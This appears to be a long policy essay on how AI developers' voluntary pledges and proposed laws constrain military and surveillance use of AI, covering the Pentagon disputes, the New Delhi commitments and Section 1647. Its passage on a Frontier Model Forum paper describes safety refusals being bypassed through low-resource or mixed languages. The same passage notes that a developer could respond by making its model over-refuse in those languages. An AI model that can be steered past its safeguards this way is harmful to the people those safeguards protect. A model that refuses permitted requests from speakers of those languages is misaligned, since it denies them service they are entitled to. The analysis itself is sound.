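In February 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to put aside their differences and join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. They wanted the rival companies to refuse together, although each could have refused separately without any legal risk. OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon that week, and Google signed one by May.

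The letter may still have had some effect. OpenAI announced red lines that closely resembled Anthropic's, and three days after signing the deal, it added the clause on purchased data. Outside lawyers and users were also complaining, so nobody can say how much of this was due to staff. At most, employees influenced the terms of a deal they could not prevent.

Employees can also help enforce promises by noticing when a company breaks them. Anthropic says it will give ordinary staff the unredacted risk reports, accept anonymous complaints about breaches of its scaling policy, and not use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. These protections are useful because outsiders see only the public version of the reports. They help less with a classified contract, which most employees cannot see.

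Several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic during 2026, according to Nolan, and one former employee, Jacob Coxon, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The crowd of more than 100 wanted a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Eleven days later, Amodei announced the training delay and called for legal limits on that practice. He described the delay as proactive, did not attribute it to the critics, and still rejected a full pause.

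### Customers, investors and charters

Claude's rise to the top of Apple's US chart on 28 February and reports of people deleting ChatGPT suggest that consumers sometimes reward a company for refusing. But app rankings measure recent downloads, not how long people keep using an app, and switching between free apps costs nothing. Claude reached the top four days after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Users apparently responded to a public fight with the government and either did not notice that the pledge was gone or did not mind.

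Consumers can only react to what they hear about. They could compare two companies' February announcements, but not the contracts behind them. Business customers have more money and better lawyers, but as buyers they care mainly about price, quality and reliable supply. Some defence contractors put pressure on Anthropic in the opposite direction when they stopped using Claude.

Investors did not initially punish Anthropic for its training delay. Nolan reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that shareholders value caution, since unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption had circulated over the weekend and may also have moved the price. Six weeks is also a short delay. A year-long pause, with hundreds of billions of dollars committed to computing, would be a much harder test.

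Anthropic's charter protects its managers from shareholders who want them to drop a commitment, but it gives outsiders little power to make them keep one. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over that balance. In a listed company, they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so at Anthropic's listing price about 24,100 shares would have been enough. But courts defer to directors who are informed and have no personal interest in the decision, and a director could sincerely believe that either keeping or dropping a red line served the public.

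The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board has a stronger position, because it could replace directors who abandoned the company's mission. The board must consult the trust about changes to the scaling policy but does not need its approval. Both must approve a risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks its rivals already pose. This check applies when a company is most tempted to excuse itself, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

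### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons
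- an internal team that tests whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

This is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who should do the checking. But as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, the accord does not set up a common auditor appointed by the government or a single testing method. If each company hires its own auditor and agrees the tests with it, one company's clean report may mean much less than another's. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could reduce the problem. But the accord is not a statute, so it cannot exempt those meetings from competition law.

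A company that ignores the accord faces no new legal penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the signatories accepted that governments might later turn the measures into law. Until then, the most likely consequence of a breach is embarrassment, and only if someone reveals the breach. The auditor and the board committee would probably know first, but under the accord they report within the company.

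Existing law offers a partial remedy because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, as it has long done with firms that break their own privacy policies. A developer that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor would run a real risk of FTC action, but one that announced it was ending independent audits would be much safer because it would have deceived nobody. Vague promises and openly revised ones are therefore the hardest to enforce.

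The accord covers whether companies control their models, not what governments do with them. A company could meet all four requirements while supplying a model for mass surveillance, as long as the model behaved as its developer intended.

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. They would go further than a periodic audit because they could watch managers make decisions instead of reading a finished report. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In November, Amodei asked lawmakers to require embedded evaluators, independent testing and audits.

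How much outside evaluators could achieve depends on who chooses and pays them, what they may publish and whether the company can remove them. Anthropic's rules for the outside reviewers of its risk reports are a reasonable model. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and should not depend on its business, and they may publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. A company that breaks a voluntary pledge to host evaluators, or removes one who causes trouble, would suffer mainly in reputation. The evaluator's departure would at least warn outsiders, whereas they may never learn that a company has ignored an internal rule.

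Amodei's other November proposal shows that a company may do much less alone than it asks of everyone. He wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. The shorter period fits its argument that it cannot slow down much unless its rivals do. Evaluators inside the company could confirm that it waited, but not that the Pentagon was respecting a red line, because they would see no more of a classified network than Anthropic's staff do.

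## Inclusion pledges and states without a frontier developer

The Pentagon and Anthropic could fight over contract terms because each had something the other wanted. Most governments have no frontier developer at home and spend too little on AI to have much influence over one abroad. Developers have made these countries a different kind of promise, the inclusion pledge, which covers how well AI works for their people but not what anyone may use it for.

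### The New Delhi commitments

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026, at the first global AI summit in the Global South. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a briefing for businesses, names eleven signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, the Canadian company Cohere and four Indian developers (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket). Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) count thirteen signatories in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India.

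The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026) reports two commitments by the companies. By the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, they are to publish statistics from "anonymised, aggregated and taxonomised usage data", meaning counts of what people use AI for, sorted into categories. They may do this themselves or contribute to an international effort.

They also promised to test their models on "a subset of languages and cultural contexts" and to work with local organisations on tests for under-represented ones. Each company can choose the tools, the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and which of its systems to test. Hindustan Times' *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* describes the subset as under-represented languages, but the wording in The Indian Express is broader, and a company could meet the testing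 part by using French and Spanish. The Indian Express wording sets a deadline only for the usage data and doesn't require companies to publish their language scores.

Mint's *AI Summit* (2026) describes the framework as an attempt to move companies from broad pledges to measurable outcomes. Yet the reported terms set no minimum number of languages or level of accuracy, so the main measurable outcome is whether a company has published something. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls the pair "safety commitments", although neither restricts what a model may do.

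The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. Companies describe their own practices in its reporting form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no system for tracking promises from one summit to the next. Both accounts can be right, because a company can report its progress without anyone checking it.

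### What signatories have published since

The deadline for publishing usage data has not passed, so a company that has published nothing has not broken its promise. Some signatories were publishing this kind of data before they signed. In September 2025, Anthropic released figures on Claude's use by country, and OpenAI released a study of how people use ChatGPT. More reports like these would be useful, but they would be weak evidence that the pledge had changed anything, a problem that also affects the 2023 White House commitments. A first report from a company that had never published one would be better evidence.

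The clearest publication on languages is the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, an industry paper from July 2026 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). All six companies that the Forum named as members when Amazon and Meta joined signed the New Delhi commitments. But they had their own security reasons for this work, so the pledge may not have prompted it.

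The paper treats less common languages mainly as a weakness that attackers can exploit. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language with little training data, because its safety training is thinnest there. Attackers can also mix languages or scripts in one prompt. Speakers of these languages benefit if developers respond by improving the model's understanding of the languages, but developers could instead make the model refuse more often in them, which would leave speakers with a worse product.

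Some signatories announced more practical work at the summit. The Asia Group reports that Anthropic is developing tests with three Indian organisations (Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI), and that Cohere's research arm announced models that cover more than 70 languages.

Several signatories made further promises elsewhere before the first New Delhi deadline had passed. In December 2026, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles", which grew out of a meeting with King Charles.

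### One test score in Chichewa

Suppose a developer tests its model on 500 health questions in Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi, and publishes the result: 62% correct, against 88% in English. Malawi's health ministry is deciding whether to put a chatbot based on the model in rural clinics. (The figures and the plan are invented.)

The ministry learns from this number, before any patient is affected, that the model gets more than a third of the questions wrong, so it might let nurses use the chatbot for paperwork but not for diagnosis. It can also ask a rival developer to test its own model on the same questions. If the first developer repeats the test next year, the ministry can see whether the model has improved.

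With 500 questions, however, chance alone could move the score by about four points either way. If only 50 of the questions are about malaria, the margin for malaria is about 13 points, too wide to tell a mediocre model from a fairly good one. The ministry would need to know the number of questions and the score for each disease.

The tests may also contain the wrong questions. Developers often translate them from English, and Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* that a translated health test may miss what local patients ask about, such as tuberculosis, which is common in India but much rarer in parts of the West. They also cite research by Microsoft which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark, so there is no second one to check a surprising score against.

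Local experts can write better tests. In India, Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built a set of health tests with community health workers, who knew which words patients use and how long patients want answers to be. Malawi's health workers could do the same, but the developer would decide whether to use their tests.

The ministry still cannot set terms for the developer. A published score gives it no right to demand that the developer correct the malaria answers before the next release, or promise never to train on patients' messages. The ministry also has little buying power. If it spent $500,000 a year, that would be one four-hundredth of the ceiling on Anthropic's Pentagon contract. Nor does it have sanctions that would worry an American company.

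A state without a frontier developer also cannot inspect the model it pays to use. It can send its own questions and read the answers, which is a useful check on the published score. But it cannot examine the training data to find out whether a drug dose came from an outdated guideline, or whether the data included the test questions. The Pentagon can reject a new version of Claude, but a small customer of a commercial service has to switch to the new version when the developer retires the old one, even if the new version is worse in Chichewa.

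Finally, the ministry could lose access to the model if the developer raised its prices or left the market, or if the US government restricted foreign access.

An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, would solve part of this problem, because a government's own copy keeps working if the developer loses interest. Cohere's multilingual models are open-weight and can run on local devices. The ministry might sensibly prefer an open model that scores 55% to a closed one that scores 62%, as long as it has staff to maintain the model and a licence that allows its intended use. The reported New Delhi terms do not include releasing open models.

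### First step or market access

The Indian government argues that it needs evidence about AI's effect on work. According to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, the IT ministry expects usage data to help governments plan for changes in jobs, skills and productivity. This is a reasonable hope, because a labour ministry that learns many people use AI for translation or bookkeeping can change its training courses before employment figures show any effect. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* welcomes the emphasis on usage data, which the organisation had recommended in its research.

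In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), Vaishnaw says that the commitments put India "at the forefront" of an approach to AI governance led by the Global South. India got the companies to discuss its priorities, which earlier summits had largely neglected, but the companies kept control of how they would carry out both promises.

Bhatia and colleagues, who work for civil society groups and universities, defend the testing pledge more carefully. They call it the first of its kind and "an essential first step", and credit years of work by researchers and campaigners. But they want the testers to be independent of the companies and the companies to publish detailed results. They fear that without these changes the pledge could become a box-ticking exercise.

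Companies may also have a commercial reason to keep the pledge. In the collection by Singh and colleagues, Charukeshi Bhatt argues that a model trained on few languages can give fluent answers that rest on another culture's assumptions, and that users may have no way to notice. Better language data would therefore make the product more useful. If she is right, keeping this pledge can bring companies customers, an incentive they lack for keeping a red line.

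Critics see the same incentive as the problem. Hickok and colleagues, from the Global Network Initiative and National Law University Delhi, write that AI summits often resemble trade shows, and that developing countries risk "renting Big Tech's models". The Asia Group's advice to businesses supports their suspicion. The group says that products which support Indian languages, along with cooperation on safety and ethics, will make it easier to win over regulators and the public. This is advice about entering a market, though a company that follows it can still serve its users well.

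Hickok and colleagues also object to how the summit made decisions. Civil society groups held many sessions but had little say in what the summit agreed. The organisers did not let them attend on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and company executives were present.

Bhatt's main criticism is about who produces the language data. She wants speakers to help build it from the start, in long-term paid jobs that treat the work as skilled. Her examples include Masakhane, a network of researchers and native speakers who build language tools for Africa. She cites research there that found digitised language, taken largely from official documents, felt alien to the people who speak it. A company could meet its commitment by testing its model on that kind of formal text.

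The companies also choose the categories in the usage data, so if India wanted to know whether call-centre workers in Hyderabad were using AI, the published tables might not show it. Giving the government raw conversations would be worse, since officials could use them to spy on citizens. Hindustan Times' *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw stressed users' privacy. It would be better to let independent researchers propose questions and have the companies answer with totals.

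The critics are right that the commitments transfer no computing power, data rights or authority. This is a slightly unfair criticism of a promise to test models, which was never presented as doing more. But the text describes language support as "helpful for democratising AI", and a country can have excellent AI in its own language while a foreign company makes every important decision about it.

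### The Declaration and the investments

Governments made their own promises at the summit in the New Delhi Declaration, which calls for wider access to AI and cooperation between countries but is not binding. Singh and colleagues report that 92 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, endorsed it, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Fifty-eight countries endorsed the statement from the previous summit, in Paris, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

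The organisers made the Declaration easier to sign by asking for very little. Singh and colleagues count 15 references to "AI safety" in the declaration from the first summit, in 2023, and none in the New Delhi text. The Asia Group reports that Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation in New Delhi, rejected global governance of AI and instead offered US partners parts of America's AI technology. His government evidently saw no conflict between that position and the Declaration.

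A separate charter on spreading AI more widely comes closer to what the critics want because it promotes access to basic resources such as computing power and data. It is also voluntary, and only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed it, about a quarter as many as endorsed the Declaration.

The investments announced alongside these texts were far more concrete. Singh and colleagues put them at more than $200 billion, while The Asia Group reports that Indian officials confirmed more than $250 billion. Most of the money is Indian, with Reliance promising $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion. Microsoft had already planned its $50 billion, which covers the whole Global South, and Google had already planned its $15 billion centre in Visakhapatnam.

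This weakens the claim that foreign developers bought their way into India at the summit. But owning a data centre does not by itself give control over the AI that runs in it. OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of a new data centre owned by Tata, an Indian conglomerate. India has legal authority over the building and its electricity supply, but OpenAI still decides what its models do and when to withdraw them.

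India could ask for more in return for hosting this equipment. Adarsh Ranjan, another contributor to the Carnegie India collection, writes that no national policy governs how data centres are built and run, although many are going up in cities short of water. Indian states offer cheap land, capital subsidies and lower electricity prices. Few of their policies mention sustainability, and those that do treat it as voluntary. Unlike the commitments the companies signed in New Delhi, conditions attached to these subsidies would be enforceable. A state could require companies that receive them to save water or reserve some computing time for local universities.

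### After the June restriction

Anthropic did not breach its New Delhi commitments when export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026, because neither commitment concerns continued access. Foreign customers could still use the company's older models.

Customers' reactions depended on how much they needed the new models. One sued. According to one software executive, others barely noticed because they had a backup plan. A small country's health ministry would probably be worse prepared than a software company, since it has fewer engineers and less money to maintain a second system.

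Foreign governments' later decisions suggest that the episode did not drive them away from American technology. India had joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on the supply of chips and minerals, in February. In November it joined the United States and other partners in a further agreement, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Poland signed its deal for Palantir's Maven the same month. Neither decision concerned access to Anthropic's models, so they are weak evidence of what either government thought of the June controls. A government can resent its dependence on a country and still buy from it because it has no better supplier. France could replace Palantir with a French supplier, but no French or Indian model was an obvious substitute for Mythos 5.

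Contracts give foreign customers little protection against US export controls. A developer can promise a year's notice before it retires a model, but if Washington requires an export licence, the developer has to obey US law whatever it has promised abroad. A government that needs guaranteed access would have to run a model itself or get a commitment from the United States.

### Surveillance of people outside the United States

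Anthropic signed the New Delhi commitments a week before it refused the Pentagon's terms. It promised in them to test how well its models serve people around the world. The red line it then defended concerns mass domestic surveillance and, as the company has publicly described it, covers only Americans.

As publicly stated, Anthropic's exception would rule out the earlier example of a search through Tulsa's phone location records, but not the same search of records from Pune, India. OpenAI's amended clause would not cover the Pune records either, because it too protects only Americans. "Any lawful use" leaves the question to US law, which gives foreigners abroad much weaker protection. In 1990, for example, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico.

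The United States has given foreigners some protection by other means. An executive order that President Biden signed in 2022 told intelligence agencies to keep signals intelligence proportionate, whatever the target's nationality, and created a court for complaints from approved countries. The Justice Department approved the European Union, Britain and Switzerland over the next two years, but not India. The order might not cover location records that an agency buys, and a president can revoke it.

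There is a case for AI suppliers to prohibit domestic surveillance but allow foreign intelligence work. A government that watches its own population can use what it learns to arrest critics or win elections, which threatens the democracy that is supposed to control it. A foreign agency usually has less power over the people it watches. States have also long spied on each other, and a supplier that refused all foreign intelligence work would be of little use to a defence ministry.

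But this argument supports ordinary espionage better than surveillance of a whole foreign city. People in Pune cannot vote out the US government or easily sue it. An American agency could also pass the results to the Indian police, who have power over the city's residents. The Pentagon's foreign search would then have the effects of domestic surveillance.

A company can restrict how its technology is used without reference to nationality. When Microsoft cut off services to Israel's Unit 8200, its president said that the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country. The people recorded were Palestinians, not citizens of the state recording them, so a ban on domestic surveillance might not have protected them. However, Microsoft applied its rule to a foreign military, and would find it harder to enforce the same rule against the Pentagon. Anthropic could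 adopt a narrower version that allows intelligence work on specific foreign targets but bans automated profiling of entire populations.

Inclusion pledges make this gap more important. Intelligence agencies have long been short of people who can read less common languages. A model that learns to answer a farmer's questions in Chichewa or Pashto also becomes better at sorting through intercepted messages in those languages. This is no reason to give speakers of those languages worse AI, but the companies have promised them better language support without promising to keep that ability from being used for mass surveillance of them.

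## National laws proposed in place of company rules

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the department turned to OpenAI. If Congress banned a use, the Pentagon could not get around the ban by changing suppliers, because a statute can bind the government and every supplier at once. Developers would also not need to refuse jointly, which might break competition law. The eight agreements of May 2026 allow "lawful operational use", so a new ban would apply to them without renegotiation.

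Replacing company rules with national law works only if the law restricts the government. Congress could instead regulate developers, but that would give officials more power over them without restricting the government's own conduct. It could also forbid officials to punish a supplier for refusing a contract term. That would make it easier for the supplier to keep a red line, but another company could still accept the term.

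### The Senate's rules for autonomous weapons

The annual National Defense Authorization Act sets Pentagon policy, and lawmakers attach other proposals to it because Congress almost always passes it. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 as its first attempt to regulate in this area. The draft largely follows a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, two senior Democrats, and borrows heavily from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted the language.

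Most of the rules are in Section 1647, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The section requires the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI while providing "appropriate human oversight", but the limits all have exceptions or gaps.

| Subject | Rule | Exception or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal force | No autonomous weapon may use it "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" | No minimum amount of judgment |
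| Human responsibility | Commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" | Design duties apply "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| Nuclear weapons | AI may not make "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation" | Another statute could allow it; choosing nuclear targets is not covered |
| Surveillance | No "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" of people in the United States | Activities "in accordance with applicable provisions of law" |
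| Senior review | Required before development and again before fielding | Close variants of a verified system need no new review |

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from Directive 3000.09, which never defined it clearly. Section 1647 sorts weapons into two levels by how dangerous a malfunction would be, but these levels don't determine how closely a commander should supervise a weapon or whether a person must approve each target.

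Kelly contributed the phrase "ultimate human responsibility", which the bill defines as a commander's ability to understand the weapon's situation, to supervise or stop its use of force, and to make sure it complies with the law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that the amendment would effectively override Trump's June order to speed up the deployment of AI. A statute outranks a presidential memorandum, but this one gives the department a lot of discretion. The requirement that operators be able to intervene applies only "when appropriate given system design", so the makers of a weapon that nobody can recall could argue that its design makes intervention inappropriate. A separate, firmer duty requires operators to keep a way to deactivate systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior", whatever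 the design.

Human judgment also depends on the information people receive. During the war with Iran, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that Maven had targeted the school because of old information, since it was no longer part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. An officer who checks a target against the same outdated database will probably approve it. Two less prominent duties in Section 1647 would be more useful here. The department would have to keep target-selection records that allow a review after an attack, and report failures and near misses to a central repository.

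The bill also covers the missile defence examples that Emil Michael raised against Anthropic. It exempts weapons that "select and engage materiel targets to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as an operator supervises them. Materiel means equipment, so the exemption would cover both drone swarms and incoming missiles. Congress can therefore allow these defences without allowing every autonomous weapon.

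Other parts of Section 1647 are weaker than the directive it builds on. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the directive requires three senior officials to approve a weapon before development and three before deployment. Section 1647 requires a review only by the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Michael holds, or by someone else the defense secretary chooses. The reviewer must consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff but does not need his agreement. The department could keep the extra approvals, but the law would not require them.

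The section also has a broad exception for emergencies. Nothing in it may prevent the "rapid development and deployment" of military AI in a national security crisis, a conflict or a war. When the committee wrote this, the United States had been fighting Iran since February, so the department could have invoked the exception from the first day. The exception probably would not excuse a prohibited use, but it could excuse skipping a review.

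### The House text and the unfinished negotiations

The House committee's version would leave most decisions to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including "requirements to preserve existing human command responsibility for the use of force". The department would also need procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. Identifying these people helps investigators after an unlawful attack, but the Pentagon would still decide how much control they need.

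The committee paired this with a framework to speed up the approval and deployment of AI models, along with a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The full House passed its bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

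The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it despite his amendment, citing the bill's $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's lack of transparency over Iran. On 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill for similar reasons.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the beginning of December, Congress had not settled the final defence bill and members of both parties were trying to add limits on AI chip exports. Section 1647 could still change or be dropped. A year earlier, negotiators had left a measure overriding state AI laws out of the final bill even though Trump supported it, MeriTalk reported. In October 2026, the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to include "robust guardrails" in this year's bill in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

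### Domestic surveillance and purchased data

The Senate text would restrict the use of AI to surveil people in the United States, but only where the surveillance is "not otherwise permissible under the Constitution". Bloomberg Tax described it as a much broader ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the country. The clause applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", so it covers data the department bought as well as data it intercepted. This addresses Amodei's complaint about purchased records. But the clause exempts activities that comply with applicable law.

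Whether the analyst in the earlier example could search Tulsa's phone location records depends on how lawyers read that exception. If the exception requires a law that authorises the search, the analyst would have to find one. If it requires only that no law forbids the search, the ban adds almost nothing to existing law.

The Pentagon could also argue that the ban does not apply to the Tulsa search. A clause near the end of Section 1647 limits the section's "requirements" to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. A court might answer that a prohibition is not a requirement, or refuse to read the section in a way that leaves the surveillance ban covering so little. It would be safer for the negotiators to add a sentence exempting the ban from this limit.

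Unlike OpenAI's amended contract, the clause protects foreigners in the United States as well as Americans. It does not protect Americans abroad or foreigners in places such as Pune. The Arms Control Association notes that rival Democratic proposals were more specific about domestic surveillance. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, also wanted to ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee left that limit out.

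In 2024, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain records they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Tulsa office belongs to neither kind of agency, so it might still have been able to buy the data. A ban that covered the whole Pentagon would close this gap.

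The intelligence agencies' existing rules on AI are much looser. Tech Policy Press' *The good bad and really weird AI provisions* describes a provision in the annual defence act that requires agency heads to "track and evaluate" how their AI performs. Such tracking could expose an inaccurate system, but it could also approve a system that profiled people accurately.

### Procurement terms and supply chain designations

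"Any lawful use" is so far an executive branch rule. It comes from Hegseth's January memorandum. In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a contract clause that would have extended a similar standard to civilian agencies. A later administration could withdraw either.

If Congress wrote the standard into law, a supplier could no longer negotiate exceptions like OpenAI's clause on purchased data. The Pentagon would have the democratic mandate it claimed in its dispute with Anthropic, but gaps in the law on surveillance and autonomous weapons would carry over into every contract, so it would make more sense for Congress to settle the limits first. Congress could also publish standard terms for all suppliers, which would answer Warren's complaint that nobody outside the May agreements knows what they contain.

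The Senate bill's procurement rules are mainly about competition. Section 1637 would require competitive bidding for AI models and favour technology that lets the department move its data and software between suppliers. It would also ban companies from using government data to train commercial products without permission. Penalties would include fines and contract termination. Procurement officials could grant exemptions on national security grounds.

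These are sensible protections for a buyer, but they also make it easier to switch suppliers. Section 1646 makes it easier still by directing the department to offer its staff a wider range of models. Without new limits on what the department may do with AI, both sections would weaken the bargaining position of the next company that refuses a contract term.

Section 1646 contains a small safeguard. If the department changes its plans to add or remove a model from its shared AI platform, it must tell Congress why within 30 days. Officials would find it harder to drop a supplier out of anger if they had to justify the decision, but they could do so after removing the model, and Congress could not veto the removal.

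A direct limit on designations would help suppliers more. Congress could restore the joint recommendation that Section 3252 required until December 2024, or make agencies hear a domestic supplier's reply before they act. It could also say in law that openly refusing a contract term is not, by itself, evidence of a supply chain risk, which would undo much of the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. The Senate bill includes a section with the same title as Section 3252, so the final bill may well change that statute.

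The Pentagon could fairly object that an American supplier can also sabotage a system, or employ someone who does. A law should therefore keep the power to exclude domestic companies when there is evidence of hidden interference. The department could still stop buying from a company whose terms it disliked, and would lose only the power to make its contractors stop doing so.

### Mandatory audits

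Other proposals regulate the developers, such as the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that Trahan was reworking the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would expand safety incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement.

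Developers could not cancel these audits when they became inconvenient, unlike the ones companies accepted in the White House accord in September. All the developers covered would bear the cost, so a careful one would not fall behind by agreeing to outside checks. But Congress would still have to decide who chooses the auditors and who sees the results. Officials who also buy AI could use an unfavourable report as leverage over a contract. Sending the reports to an independent regulator instead would reduce this risk.

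The revised bill would also override only state laws less strict than the federal one. States could therefore regulate developers more strictly, but they can't tell the federal government how to use AI, and the audits would not cover that use either.

Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of AI models that pose catastrophic risks, even if the company's managers disagree. This would give officials a power much like the one used in June's export controls. A law granting that power should set a high standard of evidence and provide quick access to a court, so that officials can't use it to settle a contract dispute.

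Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, also released a legislative outline in November. The outline is not binding, so it has not yet shifted any power between companies and the state.

### The European Union's military exclusion

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes almost the opposite approach to the Senate bill, which regulates the military but places few duties on developers. The EU Act requires companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

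The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as public bodies. Under the EU's treaties, each member state is responsible for its own national security, and governments did not want a law on commercial products to regulate their armies.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an army gives a targeting system to the police, the Act can apply to the new use. A developer also keeps its duties for a commercial model when it sells the same model to a defence ministry. If a French police force used an AI system to search a year of phone records from Lyon for people who had visited a mosque, the Act could apply to that system. If an intelligence service ran the same search purely for national security, the Act would not apply, although human rights law and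 French law still could.

The Act would therefore not help a European developer that wanted to refuse the use of its AI in autonomous weapons or surveillance for national security. The developer would have to rely on its own contract, as Anthropic did, or on the law of the country it was selling to.

### Whether a statute would work in practice

Secrecy makes both laws and contracts hard to enforce. The public cannot see a classified targeting system, and Section 1647 gives outsiders no right to sue. But Congress can demand information that a supplier cannot. Section 1647 requires an annual report to the defence committees until 2037 and protects operators who raise concerns about a weapon's reliability. Those operators may be the best source of information, since they see how a system behaves in use.

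The executive may also ignore Congress. Last year's defence act required the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of the committee by the end of June, though the department did not have to announce it. Lawmakers can respond by withholding money. The Senate bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). It also contains two limits on travel funds for Michael's own post. But budget cuts can undermine a law. Section 1647 relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check autonomous weapons, and the department has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

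Legislation is slow compared with AI development. Under last year's act, the Pentagon has until June 2027 to finish a framework for assessing its AI models and until January 2028 to assess the major ones. Developers will have released several generations of models by then. The assessments may also miss the most sensitive systems, because the act counts a system as major only if at least 500 people use it each year. Slow legislation is a serious problem for technical standards but a smaller one for bans on particular uses, since a ban on letting AI launch a nuclear weapon, for example, does not go out of date when a new model appears.

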